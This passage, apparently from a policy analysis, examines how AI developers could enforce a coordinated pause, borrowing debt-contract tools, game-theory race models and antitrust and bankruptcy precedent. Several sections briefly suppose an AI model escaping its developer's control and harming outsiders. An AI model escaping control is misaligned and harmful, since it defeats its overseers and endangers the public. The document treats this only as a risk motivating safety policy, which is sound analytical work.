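In the same document, OpenAI also tells its internal safety group to consider the risk that rivals' models already pose when the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary decision without the public acknowledgement that the escape clause requires.

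This wording dates from April 2025 and may not last. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, and in September it used the framework to rate its first Critical model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. But by then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser version of OpenAI's clause, since it lets Google match a careless company's safeguards where OpenAI must keep stronger ones. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar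 models. For models that could speed up AI research, Google considers rivals' safeguards when judging security but not when judging deployment.

The argument for such clauses is strongest for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusals achieve less, and they still annoy legitimate customers. But five developers might each reason this way, conclude that they add little to the existing risk, and together add a lot.

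The argument is much weaker for accidents. A model that escapes from OpenAI does damage regardless of what Google's models do. In the earlier example of five developers, one defector left most of the agreement's benefit intact. If the other four then returned to full speed, they would eliminate that remaining benefit, doing far more harm than the original breach.

Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does are poor deterrents. A loss reinstatement clause raises the debt of the borrower that defaults. By contrast, when a developer relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival, the rival loses little except perhaps some customers, and the public bears the extra risk. The clause might even reassure a company planning a breach, because its conduct will look less unusual once others follow. The clause makes it easier for companies to promise safeguards, since each is less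 afraid of being the only one bound by them, but it is more likely to spread a breach than to prevent one.

Developers could draft something closer to a good reinstatement clause. If a member broke a pause, the others could recover some of the speed they had given up while keeping every safeguard. The trigger could be a forbidden training run confirmed by two evaluators, not just a late report. The members could vote to overlook the breach, and any relief from the limits on speed could end after 90 days unless they renewed it.

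### Equal terms and a common yardstick

Developers would also worry that the last company to sign would get the easiest terms. Suppose four of them accept a cap on training runs, and the fifth says it will join only if its own cap is twice as high. Under an equal-terms clause, granting that request would double the cap for all five, which gives the four a reason to refuse.

But the debt version works because a better offer to one creditor costs the borrower money. Developers have no borrower to bear that cost, and the four might gladly double their caps. The agreement could then be weaker than one with a single exception. It would be safer to share only commercial benefits equally, such as lower evaluation fees, and to require an outside auditor's approval before anyone's cap rose.

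Comparability of treatment is closer to what OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argued that careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But the proposal set no first limit, named no one to check compliance and specified no consequences for companies that broke the rules.

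It did suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Using a single number would spare developers some of the arguments Zambia had, but it could also mislead them. A model that has already seen the test text scores too well, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to hack computers without making it much better at predicting text. The Paris Club uses three measures, partly for flexibility, and developers would probably need at least one measure besides perplexity, such as performance on dangerous tasks.

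### Deposits

Developers that join the agreement could place a deposit with an independent holder and lose it if they broke the terms. Unlike damages, the deposit could be collected without a lawsuit and would be safe if the developer went bankrupt. But if a breach were worth $50 billion and had a 90 percent chance of being detected, deterring it would take a deposit of more than $55 billion, which no developer would agree to lock up.

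A deposit is more useful against smaller breaches. Suppose hiding a failed test is worth $300 million to a developer and the chance of getting caught is one in two. If the developer would forfeit its deposit when caught, a deposit of just over $600 million would make the expected loss from hiding the test larger than the gain. If the developer could earn 15 percent on the money elsewhere and the account pays 4 percent, the deposit costs it $66 million a year, which is significant but which a large developer could bear.

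The forfeited money should go to a fund for safety research, because members would have a reason to accuse each other if they shared it. The sum must also be one that courts will enforce. In *Workers Trust v. Dojap* (1993), London's Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Jamaica, made a bank return a 25 percent deposit on a land sale, less any loss it could prove, because the usual figure was 10 percent. But in *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015), Britain's Supreme Court let a buyer withhold up to $44 million from a businessman who had sold his company and then competed with it, because the buyer had a legitimate interest in keeping the goodwill it had paid for. American courts look more closely at whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, so developers should record, when they sign, how they reached the figure.

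### Losing safety information or chips

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already shares information about dangers among its members. A stricter agreement could cut defectors off from this information. But a company racing ahead without knowing how other companies' models escaped is more dangerous to everyone. Members should therefore keep sending urgent warnings to all developers but withhold from defectors things with commercial value, such as a joint safety certificate that customers look for.

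Cutting off computing supplies would be a harsher sanction. Each member could put a term in its supply contracts that lets cloud and chip companies suspend deliveries if the auditor finds a breach. Suppliers might hesitate because they would lose sales, and some compete with their customers, as Google does with Anthropic, which buys computing from it. A developer that rents most of its computing power could lose its lead within weeks, while Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, would be barely affected. To make the sanction fair, the agreement might need to require a larger deposit from companies that supply themselves.

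### Models of sanctioned promises

Game theory can help assess whether such sanctions could work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost each round. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed *s* > 1, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together.

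If the prize is large enough to outweigh everything else, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when (1 − *p*)*s* is greater than 1, where *p* is the risk of disaster and *s* is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. At a speed of 1.5, this is true when the risk is below 33 percent. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so developers are still tempted to be unsafe at much higher risks. In the model, 100 players copy whichever strategy earns more, and they drift towards unsafe development whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, most players end up unsafe even though everyone would do better if all were safe.

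In the model, players can promise each other to be safe. If a player breaks its promise, the other player or an outside institution slows it down. Players who never promise face no sanction, but players willing to promise stop being safe when they meet someone who never does. The promises reduced unsafe behaviour in much of the middle range without reducing risk-taking where the model treats it as beneficial.

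The result depended on how much punishing slowed the punisher. In one version, punishment cut the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher stayed ahead. In another, the punisher's speed fell from 1 to 0 while the cheater kept moving, and some cheaters survived. An outside institution avoids this problem because it is not in the race. It worked less well when it cut the cheater's speed only to 1, the same as an honest player's.

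This supports giving the auditor or a supplier the power to punish, but several assumptions make the model too optimistic for AI. Han and colleagues assume that players detect cheating and can punish it in the next round, whereas a real developer might hide a training run for months. Their population learns from many races, but frontier developers may get only one. A disaster in the model wipes out only the unsafe developer's winnings and harms no one outside the race, so a 30 percent risk of disaster can count as acceptable. Counting the public's losses would make safety worthwhile at much lower risks and would justify sanctions in cases where the model doesn't support them. The 2026 model by Grabisch and colleagues concerns environmental treaties between countries and doesn't settle these questions.

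### Pressure and coercion

The bond cases suggest where a judge might draw the line on sanctions among developers. Oak offered every holder the same deal, and holders who refused kept their right to payment. Anglo Irish's majority bondholders voted to take almost everything from the minority. In *Azevedo v. Imcopa* (2013), the English Court of Appeal allowed a company to pay bondholders for voting yes because it had made the offer openly to all of them.

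| Sanction | Likely view of a court |
|---|---|
| Better terms for every company that signs by a set date | Acceptable pressure |
| Forfeiting a proportionate deposit after an auditor confirms a breach | Acceptable, since the member agreed to it |
| A vote by four members to take the deposit of a fifth for opposing a new rule | Probably an abuse of the majority's power |
| Suspending supplies to a member in breach, under its own contract | Probably acceptable |
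| Rivals agreeing to press suppliers to cut off a company that never signed | Open to attack as a boycott under antitrust law |

Members can therefore withhold the benefits of membership from a developer that refuses to sign, but they cannot lawfully take away what it already owns. In the earlier example of five developers, if four pause, the fifth gains 2 more by staying out than by joining. The benefits of membership, such as a certificate that large customers insist on, would have to be worth more than 2 to bring it in. If a technical lead is worth far more than the example assumes, withholding those benefits is unlikely to be enough on its own.

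## Antitrust law: when agreements between competitors are attacked as cartels

A developer that refuses to sign a pause agreement could sue the members if they persuaded suppliers to cut it off. But the agreement may be illegal even if every member joined willingly and nobody punished an outsider. Antitrust law lets customers, state governments and federal prosecutors challenge agreements among competitors. Since late 2025, plaintiffs have used it to challenge lenders' cooperation agreements and AI developers' statements about slowing down.

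### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, the ban covers most contracts, since a bakery that sells its last loaf to one customer can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court has therefore limited the ban to unreasonable restraints.

Judges treat some agreements as illegal per se and condemn them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. If two bakeries agree to bake only 500 loaves a day each, they lose in court even if the price of bread never rises. Price-fixing, agreements to limit output and some group boycotts fall into this category. Nearly all of these agreements are horizontal, meaning the parties compete with each other. Judges are more lenient towards vertical agreements, such as one between a bakery and its flour supplier.

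Courts examine most other restraints more fully under the rule of reason. According to Debtwire, a plaintiff generally has to show that the agreement affected a definable market, that the defendants had market power there, and that the agreement harmed competition more than it helped. Market power means the ability to raise prices or cut supply without losing profit. These cases take years and need economists on both sides, and plaintiffs lose most of them.

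A restraint can also escape the per se rule if it is ancillary, meaning that it is subordinate to a lawful deal that needs it. For example, a baker who sells her shop may promise the buyer not to open another one on the same street for two years. Few people would buy the shop without that promise. If two bakers agreed to stay off each other's streets without any sale or joint business, lawyers would call the restraint naked.

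Anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss, plus legal fees, and each member of the conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. Suppose 20 million people pay $240 a year for AI subscriptions, and an unlawful slowdown makes these worth 5 percent less. Subscribers lose $240 million a year, so any one developer could owe $720 million for each year of the slowdown. A company deciding whether to join a pause would have to add that potential liability to the profits it would give up.

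### Optimum's suit against its lenders

Optimum Communications, the cable company formerly called Altice USA, sued Apollo, Ares, BlackRock and other lenders in a New York federal court in November 2025 over their cooperation agreement. Optimum had $26 billion of debt and was preparing to restructure it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altice USA Sues Apollo, Ares, BlackRock Over Cooperation Pact* (2025). It alleges that the agreement covers 99 percent of its loans and bonds and requires two-thirds approval for any deal, and that the members control about 88 percent of leveraged finance, the market for lending to companies with heavy debts.

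The agreement was stricter than the company's loan terms, which let a majority of creditors approve some deals. If the members, who together hold 99 percent of the $26 billion debt, voted as a single group, those with about $8.6 billion could block a deal. Optimum believes the actual rule is stricter, because a minority in one class of debt can also block a deal for another class. If one class totaled $6 billion, for example, members with just over $2 billion of it could stop Optimum from buying back bonds in a different class, even if every holder of those bonds wanted to sell.

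Optimum accuses the lenders of a group boycott, because members may not deal with it individually, and of price-fixing, because a single committee negotiates the terms for everyone. It argues that both are illegal per se. In case the judge applies the rule of reason, it also argues that the lenders' conduct harmed it. In July 2025 it borrowed $1 billion against its network in the Bronx and Brooklyn, and an adviser estimated that the interest rate was about two percentage points above the usual rate for similar loans. The extra interest is about $20 million a year, or $60 million once damages are trebled.

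The $1 billion loan also helps the lenders, because it shows that Optimum could borrow elsewhere. Optimum replies that this kind of loan depends on a limited pool of assets and can't replace the borrowing it needs. Much of the case therefore depends on how the judge defines the market. In *Optimum's Shot Across the Bow* (2026), attorneys at Crowell & Moring expected the lenders to argue that Optimum had drawn its markets too narrowly by leaving out other sources of credit. The 88 percent figure may also overstate the lenders' power, since their agreement restricted only lending to Optimum and left them free to compete for other borrowers.

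The lenders mainly argue that US antitrust law does not apply to creditors who work together when a borrower tries to renegotiate (Bloomberg Law, *Apollo, BlackRock, Oaktree Ask Judge to Toss Altice Lawsuit*, 2026). Some precedents support them. In *United Airlines v. U.S. Bank* (2005), the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed creditors that had financed United's aircraft to negotiate as a group while the airline was bankrupt. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that lenders compete when they make loans, and that collecting the money together afterwards raises no antitrust problem. A federal court in Georgia later dismissed a suit that CompuCredit, a credit card company, brought against funds that had jointly refused to sell their notes back at a discount.

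Optimum's best answer is that its lenders agreed about future loans as well as old ones. A bank no longer competes for a loan it has already made, but it could still compete to make the next one. Crowell & Moring thought the judge would probably look at whether the restrictions went further than the lenders' joint project required, which is the ancillary restraints test. A promise not to lend the company new money is less closely tied to that project than a promise not to accept a private repayment deal, although new money is often how some lenders get ahead of others in an uptier.

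The defenders also say that borrowers benefit. Cleary Gottlieb's *Why Lender Co-Op Agreements Should Withstand US Antitrust Scrutiny* argues that dealing with one group costs a borrower less than negotiating with each lender and protects it from rival creditor factions. In March 2026, finance trade bodies told the judge that the agreements were a critical tool for preserving value for borrowers and creditors, according to MLex's *Financial groups say cooperation agreements should not fall under US antitrust scrutiny* (2026). Optimum would answer that lenders make these agreements without asking the borrower. Debtwire's analysts thought Optimum had probably pleaded enough for a Sherman Act claim, but they knew of no precedent against such agreements and thought a win for Optimum would be groundbreaking.

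### The reported deal of October 2026

The lenders moved to dismiss the case on 6 February 2026. Judge Jeannette Vargas refused to pause discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, while she considered the motion (Bloomberg Law, *Altice Suit Against Lenders to Proceed Pending Dismissal Request*, 2026). That helped Optimum, which had sued without seeing the agreement it was attacking. Optimum amended its complaint later in February, and its April brief opposing dismissal again called the lenders a "cartel" (Wittenberg, *Optimum Defends Antitrust Suit Against Apollo, BlackRock*, 2026).

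The dispute then shifted from legal argument to bargaining. On 28 September a group of creditors including JPMorgan Chase and Apollo sued Optimum, alleging that it had improperly transferred billions of dollars in assets. Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was close to a restructuring that would hand control to its lenders and settle litigation (Hearn 2026, *Debt-Plagued ISP Optimum Close to Handing the Keys to Lenders, Resolving Litigation*). The settlement would presumably cover both sides' lawsuits. One obstacle was how much the controlling shareholder, Patrick Drahi, would keep.

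The deal had still not closed by early December. Optimum skipped about $102.5 million of interest in mid-November and another $76 million on 1 December, and had 30 days after each missed payment before it was formally in default. It told regulators it wanted to "maximize flexibility" in its talks with debt holders. *Optimum risks default after missing a $76 million payment* (Hooke, 2026) covers the creditors' suit but mentions no ruling on the antitrust claims. A settlement would probably leave other lenders not knowing how large a cooperating group can grow before it breaks the law, a question they wanted Judge Vargas to answer.

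Optimum's decline doesn't show who was right about the agreement, because a company with that much debt might have declined just as far if its lenders had competed with each other. But despite its suit, Optimum still had to deal with the lenders it called a cartel, and they will own the company if the reported deal closes.

### Selecta's excluded noteholders

The first antitrust suit over a cooperation agreement came from creditors who had been left out of one. On 28 October 2025, funds holding senior notes of Selecta, a Swiss-based vending machine operator, sued the company in New York. They alleged that it had restructured its debt through an anticompetitive scheme with a favoured group of noteholders who had signed a cooperation agreement. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the funds call these arrangements "anticompetitive collusive agreements", rely on New York's antitrust law and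 the Sherman Act, and say the agreements wiped out some or all of the value of their notes.

Selecta's noteholders have a harder antitrust case to make than Optimum, because when a majority takes value from a minority, the wrong, if there is one, is usually a breach of contract. Serta's excluded lenders relied on their loan agreement, and the appeals court thought their case was strong. The Sherman Act protects competition, so the Selecta funds need to show both that the scheme harmed them and that it suppressed competition among noteholders. The claim is still worth trying because a successful plaintiff can recover triple damages.

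Customers could sue over an agreement among AI developers, complaining that members had agreed to sell them less, as Optimum complains of its lenders. Like the Selecta funds, a small developer could complain that the large developers had denied it something it needed, such as a joint safety certificate that customers demanded.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after three rival executives endorsed Dario Amodei's call to pace AI development, customers became the first to sue. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege a horizontal agreement to slow the companies' improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

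The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement is almost entirely public. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

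The plaintiffs also cite the companies' statements about antitrust law as evidence against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. A general counsel who reads that argument may well tell executives to stop mentioning antitrust law in public, which would make it harder to ask for an exemption.

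The companies have a good argument that they made no agreement. Section 1 does not cover companies that act independently, even if they act alike. "Dario is right" is an opinion about an essay, and none of the replies named a speed or a date. Courts have also been cautious about inferring an agreement from executives' public statements. Passengers sued Delta and AirTran in 2009 after executives discussed baggage fees on calls with investors and the two airlines introduced a $15 fee almost simultaneously. The judge let the case go forward, then ruled for the airlines in 2017 because the evidence was as consistent with independent decisions as with a conspiracy.

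But Amodei proposed coordination openly, while the airlines had never announced that they wanted it. The weeks of work that Lehane confirmed may matter more than the posts. Designing tests for dangerous models would be ordinary cooperation on safety, but if staff from the three companies discussed how quickly each would train its next model, the plaintiffs have something much closer to an agreement. The plaintiffs can seek the records in discovery, though the companies may ask the judge to pause it while a motion to dismiss is pending, as Optimum's lenders did.

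The harm the plaintiffs allege is that subscribers pay for products that improve more slowly than they would under competition. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that the rivals agreed progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". Altman has since promised nearly the same thing, a pace "slower than it otherwise could be".

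Harm will still be difficult to prove, because doing so requires estimating how good the missing models would have been. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the suit began, but it cited its own safety tests, and a company may delay its own product for any reason. The defendants could also argue that no slowdown took place, but they would have to persuade a judge that their public promises to slow down had made no difference.

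Amodei's November essay describes Anthropic's further steps as voluntary and unilateral. That may be accurate, but it is also how a lawyer would want a defendant in this case to describe them. This description makes the wider problem worse, because a developer that says it is acting alone gives its rivals less reason to rely on it.

### The terms that prove an agreement

Felstead anticipated this difficulty before the suit. He argues that the features that make a pause work, which are commitment, notice, verification and consequences for defection, also establish that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were. Most of the clauses that developers could borrow from debt contracts have the same problem.

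| Term | What it does for a pause | What a plaintiff could use it to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to stop when a rival's model fails a test | Prevents an honest developer from falling behind | One competitor's test result reduced another's output |
| Notice of a failed test | Lets everyone stop at once | Competitors told each other when to halt products |
| Evaluators on site | Catch cheating | The companies were policing a deal |
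| Minimum participation condition | Protects early signers | Each company signed because its rivals did |
| Deposit forfeited on breach | Deters small breaches | The group punished a member for competing |

Felstead sees little legal risk in voluntary pausing, because each company decides for itself. He sees the most risk in a formal agreement among the developers, which a judge could treat as a naked limit on output and condemn per se. Having each developer sign a separate contract with the same auditor falls between the two, because on paper the agreements are all vertical, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

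Working through an auditor might not reduce the antitrust risk much if each developer joins on condition that the others do. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one at a time to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs such as Costco. Each maker was reluctant to give up those sales unless its competitors did too, and the retailer passed assurances between them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found a horizontal agreement among the toy makers, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2000. A developer's promise to pause if rivals verifiably do the same has a similar structure. Anthropic has published a version of this promise.

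American courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that require illegal conduct, so a developer that broke an unlawful pause could use its illegality as a defense if the others sued. The lock-up clauses, deposits and court orders described earlier would then do little to enforce the pause, and the members that had stopped would still owe damages to their customers. Developers therefore need to establish that their agreement is legal before relying on its other terms.

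### Safety as a defence

The natural defence of a pause is that it prevents disasters. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from bidding against each other on price, and the society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend their rule on the ground that competition was dangerous.

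The decision does not quite settle the matter for AI. The engineers feared that customers would choose cheap, unsafe designs, a risk that building codes and liability usually address. AI developers fear that their product might escape their control and harm people who never bought it. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable towards pauses that follow a failed test and are monitored by outsiders, since the people at risk are mostly not parties to any transaction. He still doubts that judges would accept the argument that competition is too dangerous for a whole industry.

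In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. The alleged agreement delayed a safety improvement, which is the opposite of what AI developers say they want. But the case shows that section 1 can cover agreements to slow innovation as well as agreements to fix prices.

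Standards bodies offer developers a more promising model. Competitors often write safety codes together, although a strict code keeps some products off the market. Judges usually apply the rule of reason if the process is fair. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) involved an unfair one. Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. An AI agreement that let its members admit friendly small companies before a close vote would invite the same claim.

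Developers would therefore face less antitrust risk if they agreed on how to test a model and left each company to decide how to respond to the results. Customers and regulators could then see which developers had released models that failed. But this approach gives up the main benefit of a coordinated pause, because a company whose model passed could continue while another stopped.

### Why developers are more exposed than lenders

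Both kinds of agreement unite competitors who could hurt each other by acting alone, but judges are likely to see them differently.

| | Optimum's lenders | Developers in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| What they restrict | Dealings with one borrower | Their own future products |
| When they competed | Before making the existing loans | Now, over models they have not finished |
| Who gets less | Optimum | Every customer |
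| Benefit they can claim | Cheaper credit and orderly restructurings | Fewer disasters, mainly for people outside the market |
| Likely starting point for a judge | Rule of reason | Per se illegality, unless the pause serves a joint project |

The lenders are trying to collect money that Optimum already promised them, whereas developers have no existing claim to protect and no borrower in common. Developers would be agreeing to hold back what they sell, as the two bakeries did. The closest comparison is Optimum's complaint about new loans, which the lenders restricted and might otherwise have supplied. If Judge Vargas ruled against that part of the lenders' agreement, developers would be at greater legal risk. If she dismissed Optimum's case because its lenders were only collecting old debts, her decision would not help developers.

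A pause may also fail under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition. Lenders can argue that protecting their claims makes them willing to lend to the next company at lower rates. In the earlier example, a slowdown cost a developer $10 billion in profit and prevented $200 billion of expected harm, nearly all of it to outsiders. A judge applying the rule of reason could count what customers lost and leave out the $200 billion in prevented harm.

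Developers would do better to argue that safety increases demand, since people won't buy AI they don't trust. They could also make the pause ancillary to a joint venture. Suppose five companies build a shared laboratory to work out why a model escaped, and agree not to train similar models until the laboratory reports in 60 days. They could argue that the research needs the pause, because a new model might make the findings obsolete. A judge would be less convinced if the laboratory had six employees and the pause covered everything the companies were building.

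Crowell & Moring advises lenders to write down their agreement's benefits for competition, restrict nothing outside the loan in question, set frameworks instead of prices, and send sensitive information through separate teams. AI developers following this advice would record why each model on the list is dangerous, and keep release dates, prices and customer plans away from the people who discuss safety. They would also have to avoid a general limit on the pace of progress, which several of them said in September that they supported.

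### Guidance, waivers and exemptions

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they had issued in 2000, without replacing them. The old guidelines would have offered little protection for a pause. Under them, the agencies would generally not challenge a joint research effort if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work, and a pause that included every frontier developer would leave no such rivals.

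By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents had asked them to protect collaboration on AI safety. Felstead wants the guidance to specify when a judge should apply the rule of reason to a pause. Guidance would help, but it describes only what the federal agencies intend to do. It doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so the *Buist* plaintiffs could have sued even if the Justice Department had promised not to.

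The waiver Amodei asked for would also be limited, because officials can promise not to prosecute but only Congress can take away the public's right to sue. According to the *Buist* plaintiffs, no waiver existed when they filed, Congress had enacted no exemption and no agency had ordered the companies to slow down. On social media, President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

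Competitors may lawfully ask the government for a rule that would restrict them all, so the July employees' statement was legally safe. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. People who worry about AI could agree with him, because developers allowed to discuss the pace of development in private could also discuss prices or salaries, or write a safety standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet.

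Felstead agrees that the developers should not get a general exemption, and he expects concentration in the AI industry to remain a priority for enforcers. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion. Altman thinks developers can start building public confidence without any exemption. He is probably right about shared tests and incident reports, but the *Buist* suit suggests that he is too optimistic about a binding limit on training.

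Existing exemptions are poorly suited to a pause. Under a 1984 law, judges apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and companies that notify the government of a venture face single damages instead of triple. That could cover a shared safety laboratory, but the law generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives members a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. These are sensible conditions for an AI agreement too, but Congress wrote the law to increase the supply of things the country needs in an emergency, and a pause would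 reduce supply.

A statute that required developers to stop at set capability thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired with each other. Felstead considered this the cleanest solution, though he saw no sign in June that Congress was about to adopt it. The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November would work the same way, since each company would owe its duty to the government and would not need a promise from its rivals.

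## Binding those who never signed: courts, statutes and regulators

A law that limited AI training would remove the antitrust problem and, unlike a contract, would also bind companies that had never agreed to it. Governments have imposed terms on unwilling creditors many times, but only where they controlled something the creditors needed.

### How a bankruptcy judge binds creditors

When an American company restructures under chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, it sorts its creditors into classes with similar rights, and each class votes on the plan. Under the code, which FindLaw reproduces, the creditors who accept must hold at least two-thirds of the debt in the class and more than half of the claims by number. Only the votes cast count, as Frost's *Navigating Bankruptcy* notes. If a class has ten creditors with equal claims and only six vote, four yes votes meet both thresholds and can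 bind all ten. Under a single-limb bond vote, where not voting counts as a no, it would take eight.

The headcount test protects small creditors. If a company owes a bank 70 and ten suppliers 3 each, the bank holds 70 percent of the debt but only one claim in eleven, so it needs five suppliers to vote with it. *Numerosity Unwound* (2022), an article on this test, points out that the code counts claims, not the people who hold them. If the bank bought five suppliers' claims, it might be able to cast six votes out of eleven and pass the plan alone.

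A judge can also impose a plan on a whole class that voted no, which is called cramdown. At least one class that loses something under the plan must have accepted it, not counting insiders' votes. DailyDAC explains that a company may therefore trim a friendly class's rights on purpose so that its yes vote counts. The plan must also respect the order of payment. Suppose a company worth 60 owes 40 to secured lenders, who accept slower repayment, and 50 to suppliers. If the suppliers reject a plan that gives them the remaining 20, the judge can impose it anyway. The judge could not impose a plan that gave them 15 and let the shareholders keep 5, because shareholders rank below suppliers. Each creditor that votes no must also get at least what it would have received if the company had closed and sold everything.

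English law has two similar procedures. In a scheme of arrangement, every class must approve by a majority of the creditors voting, who must together hold 75 percent of the value voted, and then a judge must agree. The restructuring plan, which Parliament created in 2020, has no headcount test. A judge can impose it on a dissenting class if another class with a real financial stake has approved it and the dissenting class would be no worse off than under the most likely alternative.

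In January 2024 the Court of Appeal made that power harder to use. Adler, a German property group, had proposed to pay its noteholders in order of their repayment dates, which left the last group with most of the risk that the money would run out. The court overturned the plan because Adler had no good reason for treating creditors of equal rank so differently.

Bankruptcy courts have limited power over foreign creditors. American judges claim authority over a bankrupt company's property worldwide, but they can punish only creditors with something to lose in the United States. English courts have held since 1890 that a foreign bankruptcy does not cancel a debt governed by English law unless the creditor took part in the proceedings.

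### Greece and Barbados rewrite their own debt

A state's own parliament can sometimes bind creditors who reject a restructuring, although no judge can. In February 2012 Greece asked investors to exchange about €205 billion of bonds. Greek law governed €177.3 billion of them, and those bonds had no collective action clauses, so changing their terms required every holder's consent. On 23 February parliament changed the rule so that two-thirds of the votes by value would bind every holder, provided that holders of half the principal took part. The votes would be counted together across all the Greek-law government bonds, so if every holder had voted, blocking the deal would have taken more than €59 billion of bonds. Two weeks later holders of 82.5 percent of these bonds had accepted, and the law bound the rest.

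If the Greek parliament had cut the payments directly, without a bondholder vote, bondholders might have challenged the cut as expropriation under the Greek constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights. Holding a vote looked wise in 2016, when the European Court of Human Rights, in *Mamatas v. Greece*, rejected the claims of more than 6,000 small investors who had lost money against their will.

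The Greek parliament had no such power over bonds governed by foreign law, mostly English law. These made up nearly all of the €6.4 billion in bonds whose holders stayed out of the deal. When one of them came due on 15 May 2012, Greece repaid the remaining €435 million in full. Dart Management, a fund that had also held out against Argentina, reportedly owned almost all of it. Investors who joined the exchange received a package worth about 23 cents per euro, or roughly €100 million for a holding of the same size. The main difference between the two groups was which country's law governed their bonds.

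Greece had just cut its debt by about €107 billion, and it probably found it cheaper to pay the holdouts €6.4 billion than to risk another default. It could not change the terms of its new bonds by statute, as it had with its old Greek-law bonds, because it issued the new ones under English law.

*The Bajan Debt Restructuring* (2020) reports that the lawyers behind Greece's deal used the same "local law advantage" in Barbados in 2018. Barbados's *Debt Holder (Approval of Debt Restructuring) Act, 2018* covered Treasury bills, bonds, bank loans and unpaid government bills in local currency. Approval required holders of more than half the debt to vote, and more than 75 percent of the value voted to be in favor. Debt held by the government and its central bank did not count.

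The act treated all holders as one class for voting but offered them very different terms. Pensioners and banks kept their full principal and took lower interest over a longer period, while the National Insurance Scheme lost 37.5 percent of its principal. One insurance group, Sagicor, got its own series of new bonds. A chapter 11 judge would normally expect creditors treated so differently to vote in separate classes, and a single-limb bond vote would have required offering everyone the same terms. A legislature can write looser rules than either of these, which makes a statute more powerful and easier to abuse.

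The domestic exchange closed in November 2018 with every holder included. The act did not cover Barbados's foreign bonds or a loan that Credit Suisse had arranged, and the government took another 13 months to settle those by negotiation.

### Limits on what holdouts can collect

Other laws limit what a holdout can win in court without changing the debt itself. Britain passed one in 2010, after the investment company Donegal had bought old Zambian debt for about $3.3 million and won about $15 million in a London court. The act, which covers only a fixed set of old debts, stops creditors of the world's poorest indebted countries from recovering more in British courts than they would have received under an international debt relief scheme.

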